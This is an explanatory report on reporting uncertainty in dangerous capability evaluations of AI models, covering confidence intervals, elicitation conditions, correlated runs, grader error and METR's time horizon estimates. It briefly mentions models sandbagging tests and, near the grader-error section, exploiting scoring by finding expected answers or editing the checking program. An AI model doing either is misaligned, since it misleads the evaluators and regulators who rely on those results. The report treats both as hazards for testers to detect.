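# Reporting uncertainty and conditional assumptions in dangerous capability evaluations

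## What a capability result says and what it leaves unsaid

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm. Most of these tests concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or the automation of AI research itself. The result is a number, such as a success rate, or a short verdict that the model did or did not reach some level of ability. People who never saw the test then use the result to decide who may have the model and with what protections. Each result is an estimate that holds for one particular way of testing.

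The tests differ widely in cost and in how closely they approximate the harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from an association of AI developers, describes three common approaches. Relative assessments compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model the developer has already judged safe enough to release. Bottleneck assessments look for a specific skill that attackers need but lack, such as hands-on laboratory technique for a novice who wants to make a pathogen. Threat simulations have people work through a long stretch of a mock attack, some with the model and some without it. The difference in success between the two groups is the model's uplift.

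Developers do most of this testing themselves. Governments also test models, mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Department of Commerce and the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom. Independent evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, do too. All three groups can test the same model. Anthropic said, according to Quartz, that the US government, the UK institute and outside organizations had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models before their launch in June 2026. But outside testers depend on the developer for access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that the UK institute might not get the newest models from either company at all.

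### From a test to a release decision

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has a "High" level and a "Critical" level above it. In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met that description, but treated it as High and applied the matching safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts all three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) at High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and below High in AI self-improvement.

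The release of GPT-5.6 is also an example of a government using such tests. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that directed agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber skills of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides what level of cyber skill makes a model a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The order expressly does not create a licensing requirement.

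OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, before that framework existed. At the government's request, it limited the model to a small group of partners. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) says this was to allow time for capability assessments. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that CAISI ran additional tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. The public release followed on July 9. The source who spoke to Axios called this a green light, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted".

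Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Conner had already argued this at length in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. That article relies on the government's earlier use of export controls against Anthropic, which Conner thinks made it hard for OpenAI to refuse. The Center is an advocacy group opposed to the administration, and the White House disputes the label, but it is clear enough that the broad release came after the government's tests. The administration has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot check which models it covers or what conditions the testers assumed.

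OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a test in which researchers set the model to work on the browsers Chromium and Firefox. The model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it "did not autonomously produce a functional full-chain exploit under the conditions tested". (A full-chain exploit links several flaws into one working attack.) Readers need to know what those conditions were to use this result.

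### What lies behind one number

Suppose testers give a model 40 hacking tasks and it solves 12. The 30% success rate is a point estimate, a single number with no range attached. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 16% to 44%. If testers repeated the study many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true success rate.

The same 30% also depends on test conditions that the interval does not account for. The testers had to get the model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training, which is called elicitation. They ran the model in a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and memory and lets it act in many steps. They set a token budget, which caps the amount of text the model may read and write on one task. They decided whether to leave the safeguards on, meaning the refusals that training instills, the filters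 that catch dangerous requests and the checks on user accounts. The result also depends on whether they had fine-tuning access, which lets testers train the finished model further and can change its skills and weaken its refusals.

One product can have many such settings. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a new maximum reasoning effort and an "ultra" mode that spreads work across subagents. On ExploitGym, a benchmark of cyberattack skills, OpenAI found that the models performed better as their reasoning increased, so GPT-5.6 has no single score whose uncertainty could be reported.

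So three different things can be wrong with the 30%, and they call for different remedies.

Spread comes from testing a limited number of tasks a limited number of times. Another 40 tasks of the same sort, or another run on the same 40, would have given a somewhat different result. The confidence interval describes this spread, and adding tasks and runs narrows the interval.

The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test drew out of a model and what better elicitation would draw out. Adding tasks does not narrow this gap, because running a poor prompt on 4,000 tasks gives a very precise estimate only of how the model performs with that prompt. Better elicitation can only raise the estimate of what the model can do, so the uncertainty from the gap runs upward, whereas an ordinary confidence interval extends both ways.

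A capability result also depends on who the user is and what access that user has. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that what frontier systems can do depends on context, prompting, connected tools and the other systems they interact with. Anthropic's two June models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, are the same underlying model (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 went to a few vetted partners with fewer. How much the model helps an attacker therefore depends on whether the attacker has public access or a partner's access.

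GPT-5.6 has a similar history. In August OpenAI had a cyber version that refuses security researchers far less often. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff used it to find two flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and that an attacker could have chained them to escape the browser's sandbox. This is consistent with the June result, which concerned what the model could do alone, because in August experts were working with a different version. But the August finding would have surprised someone who had read the June sentence without its last four words.

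### Why a wider interval does not help

Widening a result's uncertainty range does not make up for leaving out the conditions under which it was measured. Suppose an engineer brakes a car from 100 km/h twenty times on a dry road and reports a stopping distance of 40 meters, with a confidence interval from 39 to 41. On ice, the same car might need 300 meters. Two hundred more runs on the dry road would narrow the interval without bringing it any nearer to 300. If the engineer instead reported "39 to 300 meters", drivers on dry roads would have a less useful answer, and drivers on ice still would not know how much room to leave. Both groups need to know that the original figure is for a dry road, and drivers on ice also need a separate test.

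Averaging over conditions to give a single interval suits capability tests badly, because nobody draws the conditions at random. A developer decides whether to ship a model with its filters, and an attacker looks for the setup in which the model helps most. Averaging is reasonable for an insurer who uses a year's weather to give an interval for a random day.

### Success, failure and the lower bound

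The 12 solved tasks are stronger evidence than the 28 failed ones. A model that solved a task can do it under those conditions. Testers still have to rule out a few errors, such as answers in the training data or a loophole in the scoring, but one sound success is enough. A model that failed may lack the skill, but it may also have refused, run out of budget or been held back by a badly built scaffold. The Frontier Model Forum tells testers to check low scores for refusals and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by the model). To show that the model can't do a task, testers would have to rule out success with any better prompt, better tool or larger budget, including prompts and tools that nobody has invented yet.

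Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model around this asymmetry. They place danger on a single scale, and the AI system has a true level $y_t$ that nobody can see. Tests aimed above that level always fail. Tests at or below it may detect the ability or miss it, and a function $r(u)$ describes how sensitive the tests are at each level $u$. The testers' estimate, $\hat{y}$, is the highest level at which any test detected something. It is a lower bound, and the probability that it comes out no higher than some level $y$ is

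$$P(\hat{y} \le y) = \exp\left(-\int_{y}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

The formula comes from dividing the range between $y$ and $y_t$ into thin slices. In each slice, the tests miss with probability $1 - r(u)\,du$. The estimate stays at or below $y$ only if the tests miss in every slice, and multiplying these probabilities gives the exponential.

If $y$ is a capability threshold, this is the probability of missing a dangerous model. The paper's illustration uses a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5, and two testing programs, one four times as sensitive as the other. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce its figures. For a model whose true level is 6, one unit past the threshold, the strong program fails to detect the crossing with probability $e^{-2}$, about 14%, and the weak one with probability $e^{-0.5}$, about 61%. At level 10, the weak program's chance of having missed the crossing falls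 to 8%.

That recovery depends on having good tests at the higher levels. When Bova and colleagues lowered test sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if nobody had the resources to write harder tests, the weak program's chance of missing the crossing altogether rose to about 40%, compared with about 10% for the strong one. When they also moved the threshold into this poorly tested range, both programs missed the crossing more than 80% of the time. Finding no dangerous ability therefore means little without some idea of how many tests could have detected it.

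These percentages come from invented inputs, and no one has measured $r(u)$ for a real set of tests. The model also leaves out false alarms, so its estimate can never be too high. (The paper calls the resulting bias positive, but its own formula gives a negative number, meaning the estimate is below the truth on average.) The model can represent weak elicitation as a low $r(u)$, but it can't represent the choice of conditions, because it gives each AI system one true level of danger, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would need two.

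### Declaring the assumptions

If a failed test is weak evidence by itself, any argument from failed tests to safety needs further assumptions, which *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out. Evaluators usually list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxies for the harmful tasks, try to get the model to do them, and act if it succeeds. If it fails, they infer that the model is safe to deploy. For a model that already exists, this inference assumes that the list of threats was complete, the proxies were valid and elicitation was adequate.

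A proxy is valid here only if failing it implies failing the real task, so it must be something that no attacker could do without. If there is another route to the same harm, a model can fail the proxy and still be dangerous.

How defensible these assumptions are depends on the threat. Barnett and Thiergart think adequate elicitation may be a defensible assumption for human misuse if evaluators have more access than attackers will. For example, evaluators might get fine-tuning access and a version without safety training, while the public gets only a monitored service. For a model that acts on its own, evaluators would have to get close to the true limit of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way for evaluators to show that they have. Forecasts about future models need further assumptions, such as that warning signs appear well before the dangerous ability does, with a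 large enough gap in computing power for testers to notice and stop.

The paper proposes that regulators require developers to publish these assumptions and justify them, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. If the justifications fall short, it proposes that high-risk development stop. This last step is contentious because the paper also says that many of the assumptions cannot be well justified today, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would halt frontier development now, whatever the tests found. A regulator who rejects the halt still has reason to require disclosure, because without the list of assumptions no one can tell how far a result applies beyond the specific tests.

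In its statement about GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI names the two browsers and the standard of success, and concedes that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools. The kind of declaration Barnett and Thiergart want would also give the scaffold, the token budget, the number of attempts and the state of the safeguards alongside that statement, with a reason to believe that a capable attacker could not have done better.

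## How the spread around a score is computed

Once testers have fixed the scaffold, the token budget and the safeguards, they can work out how much chance might have affected the score. Many start from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), by Miller of Anthropic, which applies formulas long used in other sciences to language model testing. Miller treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. The score estimates how the model would do on that larger set, and the interval shows how far off the estimate could be.

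### From runs to an interval

Suppose a model attempts $n$ independent tasks once each and solves a share $\hat p$ of them. The standard error is the typical distance between a score like this and the true rate:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The usual 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. For 12 solved tasks out of 40, the standard error is 7.2 points, which gives the range of 16% to 44% in the previous section. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of $n$, testers need four times as many tasks to halve the interval's width.

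*Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* reports that when AI developers plot error bars at all, the bars almost always show one standard error each way. These bars contain the true value only about 68% of the time. Doubling their length gives roughly a 95% interval.

Now suppose a model attempts 50 tasks five times each and succeeds in 75 of the 250 runs, which is again 30%. Putting $n = 250$ into the formula gives an interval of about plus or minus 6 points. This is too narrow, because 250 runs on 50 tasks provide less information than 250 runs on different tasks. A model that has solved a task once will probably solve it again, and one that lacks a necessary skill will fail all five times, so the later runs on a task mostly repeat the first result.

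Statisticians measure this repetition with the within-task correlation, $\rho$ (also called the intraclass correlation). It is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks, with the rest coming from luck on each run. At $\rho = 0$ a repeat is as informative as a new task. At $\rho = 1$ the model always passes or always fails a given task, so repeats add nothing. With $m$ runs per task, the variance of the score is larger than the simple formula implies by a factor of

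$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If $\rho$ is 0.6, the factor is $1 + 4 \times 0.6 = 3.4$. The interval becomes $\sqrt{3.4}$, or about 1.84, times as wide, which makes it roughly plus or minus 10 points. The 250 runs give about as much precision as 74 independent runs.

Extra runs on the same tasks would narrow the interval only slightly. It is plus or minus 12.7 points with one run per task, and would be 10.5 with five runs per task (250 runs in total) and 9.8 with an unlimited number. Running 250 different tasks once each would narrow it to 5.7.

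A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran two models 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks for AI assistants, and found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents, measured 0.48 in a pilot, and *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) found 0.80 in the most extreme of its seven collections of agent runs. It is also easy to count every run as independent by mistake. Mustahsan and colleagues give a standard error formula that divides by the total number of runs, although a later formula in the same paper separates the two sources of variance correctly. Miller warns against dividing by the total number of runs.

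The easiest fix is to average the runs on each task, then compute the standard error from the spread of the 50 task averages. This doesn't require estimating $\rho$.

Testers with a fixed budget should therefore usually add tasks rather than repeat runs. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. Repeats are still useful when no more tasks exist, which is common when experts have to write each one. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a method for splitting a budget between tasks and repeats that cut the width of the intervals by a median of 31% compared with spreading runs uniformly. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, is a poor way to reduce the spread. The runs on each task agree more, but in one of Miller's examples the variance between tasks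 triples. The model also no longer behaves as it would in use.

This calculation assumes that the tasks represent a larger set of possible tasks. *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025) quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who points out that even "sample size" is ambiguous with 3 topics, 150 questions, 10 samples per question and one trained model. If only the 50 tasks in the example mattered, the interval would reflect only random variation between runs and would shrink to plus or minus 3.6 points. Dangerous capability tests use tasks to represent attacks that nobody has written down, so the wider interval is the relevant one.

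### Tasks that share a source

Different tasks can also resemble each other. Ten hacking challenges from one competition may all be solvable with the same trick, and twenty questions about one laboratory protocol may all require knowing that protocol. The same formula applies, with related tasks in place of repeated runs. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but increased it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

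*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a small language model on sets of 100 grade-school math problems. When the problems came from 100 different templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 points between sets. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, it typically varied by 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time. Widening the interval using a correlation estimated from earlier results raised that coverage to between 93% and 98%.

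Math templates are an extreme case, since their variants are near copies. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks from 12 software projects, the median correlation within a project was only 0.034. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks picked at random. A suite built around a few attack scenarios probably falls between these cases, but readers can't tell where unless the testers publish the number of scenarios as well as the number of tasks. When tasks have no source labels, Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, group prompts by similarity of meaning and adjust for the groups.

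### When the model never succeeds

The usual formula fails at a score of zero, which is the score a developer would most like to rely on. If a model solves none of 20 tasks, $\hat p$ is 0, the standard error is 0, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

A better approach is to ask which true rates could plausibly have produced 20 failures. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of failing 20 independent tasks is $(1-p)^{20}$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

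$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

The model could solve about 14% of such tasks and still have a 5% chance of failing all 20, so 14% is the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate. To bring that bound below 1%, testers would need 299 independent tasks without a success.

Repeating the same tasks may barely lower the upper bound on a model's success rate. If a model fails each of 20 tasks five times, counting these as 100 independent failures would put the bound at 3%. But if the model tends to get the same result each time it attempts a task, the evidence is still close to that from 20 single attempts, and so is the bound. The bound applies only to tasks of the same kind under the same elicitation.

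### Intervals for small test sets

The usual interval is unreliable when there are few tasks and the success rate is near 0% or 100%, and a score of zero is the worst case. The interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell-shaped normal curve. In these cases the possible scores are lopsided, but the interval is symmetric, so one success in 20 gives a range from about −5% to 15%. The standard error also comes from the same few results, so an unlucky run of failures lowers the score and makes it look more certain.

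Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks, where they knew the true rates. Even with 100 tasks, the normal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller sets. They compared it with several alternatives. Here is what each gives for two small results, rounded to whole percentages:

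| 95% interval | How it works | 12 of 40 | 0 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Goes 1.96 standard errors either side of the score | 16–44% | 0–0% |
| Bootstrap | Redraws the tasks thousands of times with replacement and takes the middle 95% of the scores | 18–45% | 0–0% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | Keeps every true rate under which the observed count would not be surprisingly high or low | 17–47% | 0–17% |
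| Wilson | Uses the normal curve, but with the standard error that each candidate rate would imply | 18–45% | 0–16% |
| Bayesian | Starts with every rate equally likely and updates on the results | 18–46% | 0–16% |

(The exact interval reaches 17% for zero successes, where the bound above was 14%, because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.)

The choice of method hardly matters for a score of 12 of 40, but it matters a great deal for 0 of 20. There the bootstrap is no better than the normal formula, because redrawing from 20 failures always produces 20 failures. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran a larger set of simulations and found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly all of them. Arawjo advises strongly against them below 100 items and recommends Wilson's interval for a single success rate.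 The bootstrap is more useful for quantities that are not simple averages, and METR uses one for its time horizon estimates. It can also account for the grouping of runs by redrawing whole tasks, as *ClawsBench* does, but it needs enough groups to redraw. Qiu found that when all 40 coding tasks came from a single project, the interval from a bootstrap over projects never contained the true score.

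Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval and consider the exact interval wider than necessary. The exact interval is still useful for supporting a claim that a model is safe, because there it is better for the interval to be too wide than too narrow.

The Bayesian method produces a credible interval, which contains the true rate with 95% probability given the prior (what the testers assumed before seeing the data). If the prior treats every rate as equally likely, the updated belief after $s$ successes in $n$ tasks is a Beta$(1+s,\ 1+n-s)$ distribution. The simulations by Bowyer and colleagues favored this method somewhat, because they drew the true rates from the same flat distribution that the method assumes. When they drew the rates from other distributions, the method still generally did no worse than the normal interval. The report needs to state the prior, because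 testers who began nearly certain that a model was harmless would get a much more reassuring interval from the same 20 failures.

### Pooling results across tasks

Four of these five methods, as used in the table, treat each result as independent, and so does the simple Bayesian one, so none of them can take 75 successes in 250 runs at face value. The UK AI Security Institute has built software for grouped results of this kind, which Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe in *HiBayES*. It fits a hierarchical model, in which runs belong to tasks, tasks to subject areas, and so on. For runs within tasks, the core is

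$$\theta_j \sim \text{Beta}\big(p\varphi,\ (1-p)\varphi\big), \qquad y_j \sim \text{Binomial}(m, \theta_j)$$

Each task $j$ has its own success rate $\theta_j$, and $y_j$ is the number of successes in $m$ runs. The average rate across tasks is $p$, and $\varphi$ controls how much the rates vary between tasks. When $\varphi$ is small, most tasks have success rates near 0 or 1. The within-task correlation is $1/(1+\varphi)$. The invented example has $p = 0.3$ and $\varphi = 2/3$, which gives a correlation of 0.6.

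This shape matches how agents behave. Luettgau and colleagues tested four AI models on 165 GAIA tasks, with ten runs per task. On most tasks, a model either passed all its attempts or failed them all. A statistical model with a separate success rate for each task fitted the data better than one without.

The software estimates all the rates together, so the results on each task affect the estimates for the others. The fewer runs a task has, the further its estimate moves toward the average. With the values from the invented example, a model that passed both of two runs of a task would get an estimate of about 83%, and one that passed all of fifty runs would get about 99%. Luettgau and colleagues say this gives stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. But the stability depends on the tasks being alike. If a model is weak at most attacks and unusually good at one, pooling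 lowers its estimate for that one, and in a safety test the exception may be the most important finding. More runs of that task reduce this effect.

Testers using this method must also decide what an overall score means. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items. Averaging every item gives about 78%, because there are more reasoning items, while HiBayES puts the overall rate midway between the two areas, at about 66%. Neither figure is wrong, but the interval around the HiBayES rate depends heavily on the prior, because two areas provide very little evidence about how a third might turn out.

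### Comparing two models

Testers often need to know whether a new model is more capable than one already judged safe to release. If both models attempted the same tasks, Miller recommends taking the difference in their scores on each task and computing the standard error of those differences. Comparing the models' separate intervals would discard information, because the same tasks were probably hard for both.

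Suppose model A solves 15 of 50 tasks and model B solves 22. B solved eight tasks that A failed and failed one that A solved. If the scores are treated as separate samples, they differ by 14 points, plus or minus 19, so B might be no better. Comparing the models task by task narrows the margin to plus or minus 11, because the 41 tasks on which they agreed no longer add noise. McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend, uses only the nine tasks on which the models disagreed. If the models were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as eight to one would happen about 4% of the time.

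For small sets, Arawjo prefers an adjusted interval by the statisticians Bonett and Price. In the simulations, it had better worst-case coverage than the paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues. With several runs per task, testers should average within each task before taking differences.

Luettgau and colleagues use a simpler rule that can mislead. They conclude that two models differ if their intervals do not overlap, and that they perform equally if one interval lies entirely inside the other. In the example above, the separate intervals (17% to 43% and 30% to 58%) overlap even though the paired comparison finds a difference. A ten-task test gives such a wide interval that many other models' intervals would fit inside it, so the rule would treat those models as equal only because the test was small. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), also from the UK institute,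 describes a better way to support a claim of "no more capable". Testers decide in advance what margin is too small to matter, then check whether the whole interval for the difference falls within it.

Detecting a small difference between two models' scores takes many tasks. In Miller's worked example, detecting a 3-point difference four times out of five takes 969 questions. The example contains an arithmetic error, though. Its own formulas give a variance of 1/12 for the paired difference, not 1/9, so about 730 questions are enough. With the corrected variance, a test with 50 tasks could reliably detect only gaps of about 11 points or more.

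### Average success and success in k attempts

A score of 30% is usually the average over all runs. Many reports instead give pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The right measure depends on the threat. An attacker who can tell when an exploit has worked can keep trying until one does, so pass@k with a large $k$ better reflects the risk. The average is more relevant when each failed attempt takes weeks of laboratory work, because that allows few tries.

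Calculating pass@5 from the average success rate, or the reverse, requires knowing how the successes are distributed across tasks. If each task in the invented example had the same 30% success rate, pass@5 would be $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%. With a within-task correlation of 0.6 and the distribution that HiBayES uses, pass@5 would be about 48%. If the model always passed or always failed each task, pass@5 would be 30%, the same as the average.

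To estimate pass@k for a task with $c$ successes in $n$ runs, testers compute

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible sets of $k$ runs that contain at least one success. They then average over tasks. The uncertainty is harder to get right than for a simple average. The correction that repaired Qiu's intervals for average success failed for pass@16, where the "95%" intervals contained the true score only 76% of the time with ten templates. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes replacing the measure with a Bayesian estimate of average success and a credible interval, and found that this gave stable rankings of models on math competitions with fewer runs. That is a good reason to use it for rankings, but a safety tester still needs to know what a persistent attacker could achieve.

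### Errors outside the interval

Every method so far assumes that each run was graded correctly. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 5% of failed attempts, and a model can't do any of the tasks. The model will score about 5%, and adding tasks will only narrow the interval around 5%. In a safety test, a grader that rejects real successes does more harm, because it makes the model look less capable than it is.

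Both simple programs and AI graders make these errors. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* notes that automatic checkers mislabel outcomes on live websites, which is why benchmark builders still pay experts to read whole transcripts. AI graders can also be consistently biased, for example toward long answers or their own output. Dubois and colleagues propose a regression that estimates each tested model's ability together with each grader's biases. An extra term for particular pairings of grader and tested model shows whether a grader favors its own model, and terms for individual items help separate consistent bias from random disagreement. They demonstrated the method only on simulated data, so the paper does not show how large these biases are in real capability tests.

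High agreement with human graders is weaker reassurance than it seems. On five-point ratings, Arawjo found that the risk of declaring a false difference between models was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a level researchers call "almost perfect". On pass/fail results, better agreement lowered the risk without removing it. Arawjo's remedy is prediction-powered inference, which in its basic form estimates the true average as

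$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (y_j - f_j)$$

Here $f$ is the AI grader's score on each of $N$ items, and $y$ is a human's score on a random sample of $n$ of them. The second term is the grader's average error, and the interval is wider when the sample estimates that error less precisely. The interval therefore accounts for grader error, provided that the sample is random and humans grade it correctly. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels.

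There is no such correction for broken tasks. A task with a missing file or a wrong answer key counts as a failure for every model. If four of the 20 tasks in the earlier example were broken, the real result was 0 of 16, and the bound rises from 14% to 17%. Repeated runs can't reveal the problem, because a model fails every time on both a broken task and one that is too hard. To find the broken tasks, someone has to try to solve them or read the transcripts.

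Contamination usually raises scores instead. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* that a model trained on the test material may score higher than it would on new tasks. The interval then describes how well the model would do on other tasks it had already seen. The network suggests keeping questions or answers private and checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample.

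A model can also exploit the scoring, for example by finding the expected answer in a file that the testers left accessible or by editing the program that checks its work. The checker then records a success even though the model never did the task. In a cyber evaluation, the exploit may itself be evidence of skill, but a different skill from the one the task was meant to measure. Testers therefore need to read the transcripts of successful runs as well as failed ones. If they report the score with and without the exploited runs, readers can see how much the score depended on those runs.

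## A worked case: METR's time horizon estimates

A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it is expected to succeed at a given rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert would need. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, plots time horizons against model release dates, and the chart has become one of the most widely shared pictures of AI progress. METR publishes an interval with each estimate and has tested how much the estimates change under other reasonable analyses, so readers can compare the uncertainty in the interval with the uncertainty that comes from the choice of analysis.

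METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) reported that the time experts take on a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. The time horizon is based on this pattern. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the horizon is most relevant to automated AI research and, to a lesser degree, to cyberattacks.

### From passes and failures to hours

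To measure how long each task takes humans, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to complete it as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. When a task has no usable human time, often because nobody finished it, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that this applies to 29% of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, the suite METR adopted in January 2026.

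The model then attempts each task six to eight times, within a token budget and a time limit, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check for runs that exploited the scoring. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's success rate $p$ to the task's length $t$:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}} \qquad\text{or, equivalently,}\qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

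The left side of the second form is the odds of success. When a task's length equals $h$, the right side is 1, which means a 50% success rate, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ controls how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. With a slope of 1, doubling a task's length halves the odds.

For each AI model, METR picks the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed results most likely. Related tasks count for less because METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

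The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, and solving for $t$ gives

$$h_{80} = h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours if the slope is 0.6, and about 2.6 hours if the slope is 0.9. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ by about a factor of two in the length of task they complete 80% of the time.

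The 80% horizon is not measured separately, though. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the main researchers behind the method pointed out that two parameters cannot fit the top and bottom of the curve independently. If a model improves only on very long tasks, the fitted curve can flatten and the 80% horizon can fall.

A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length can still succeed every time on some tasks of that length and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is the within-task correlation from the previous section, and METR's curve doesn't account for it. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all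 failures, but in METR's data 83% are.

### The bootstrap and why its intervals widen

METR computes its intervals with a three-level bootstrap, which accounts for related tasks and repeated attempts. Each iteration resamples the task families, then the tasks within each family, then the attempts within each task, and refits the curve to get a new horizon.

For most of the chart's history, these intervals ran from about half the estimate to about double it. They have since become much wider. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The METR researcher did not know whether the true figure was closer to three and a half hours or six and a half. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months later. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate for that model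 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, or about three and a half doublings. Even if horizons double every four months, that is over a year of progress.

The intervals widen because the suite has too few tasks that are long enough to challenge the models. To locate the point where success falls to 50%, METR needs tasks both below that point and well above it. But no task in the suite takes a person more than 30 hours, and only 19 take more than eight. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those 19 at least some of the time. With a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, the curve predicts 37% success even on a 30-hour task, so the suite has no tasks long enough that the model should nearly always fail. When a redraw omits a few of the hardest task families, few failures on long tasks remain to limit the estimate, and the horizon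 rises sharply. The lower end of the interval is better supported because the suite has many more short and medium tasks.

METR had expanded the suite shortly before this happened. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new version as nearly saturated. On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". The intervals can't show this problem because a bootstrap only resamples existing tasks. An upper bound of 66 hours therefore comes from extending the curve to more than twice the length of the longest task.

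Critics have asked why METR didn't write more long tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that Opus 4.6 succeeded on 94% of tasks between 16 minutes and about an hour, so its 98% success rate on the 82 tasks under four minutes adds almost no information about the 50% point. One commenter on the post replied that novel tasks are hard to design at scale, especially when they require long human baselines, and that several researcher-years had gone into an incomplete set. The critics are right that METR needed more long tasks, but the reply explains why producing them was slow. A 30-hour task takes most of a working week for each person who attempts it, and some attempts fail.

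### Choices that move the estimate

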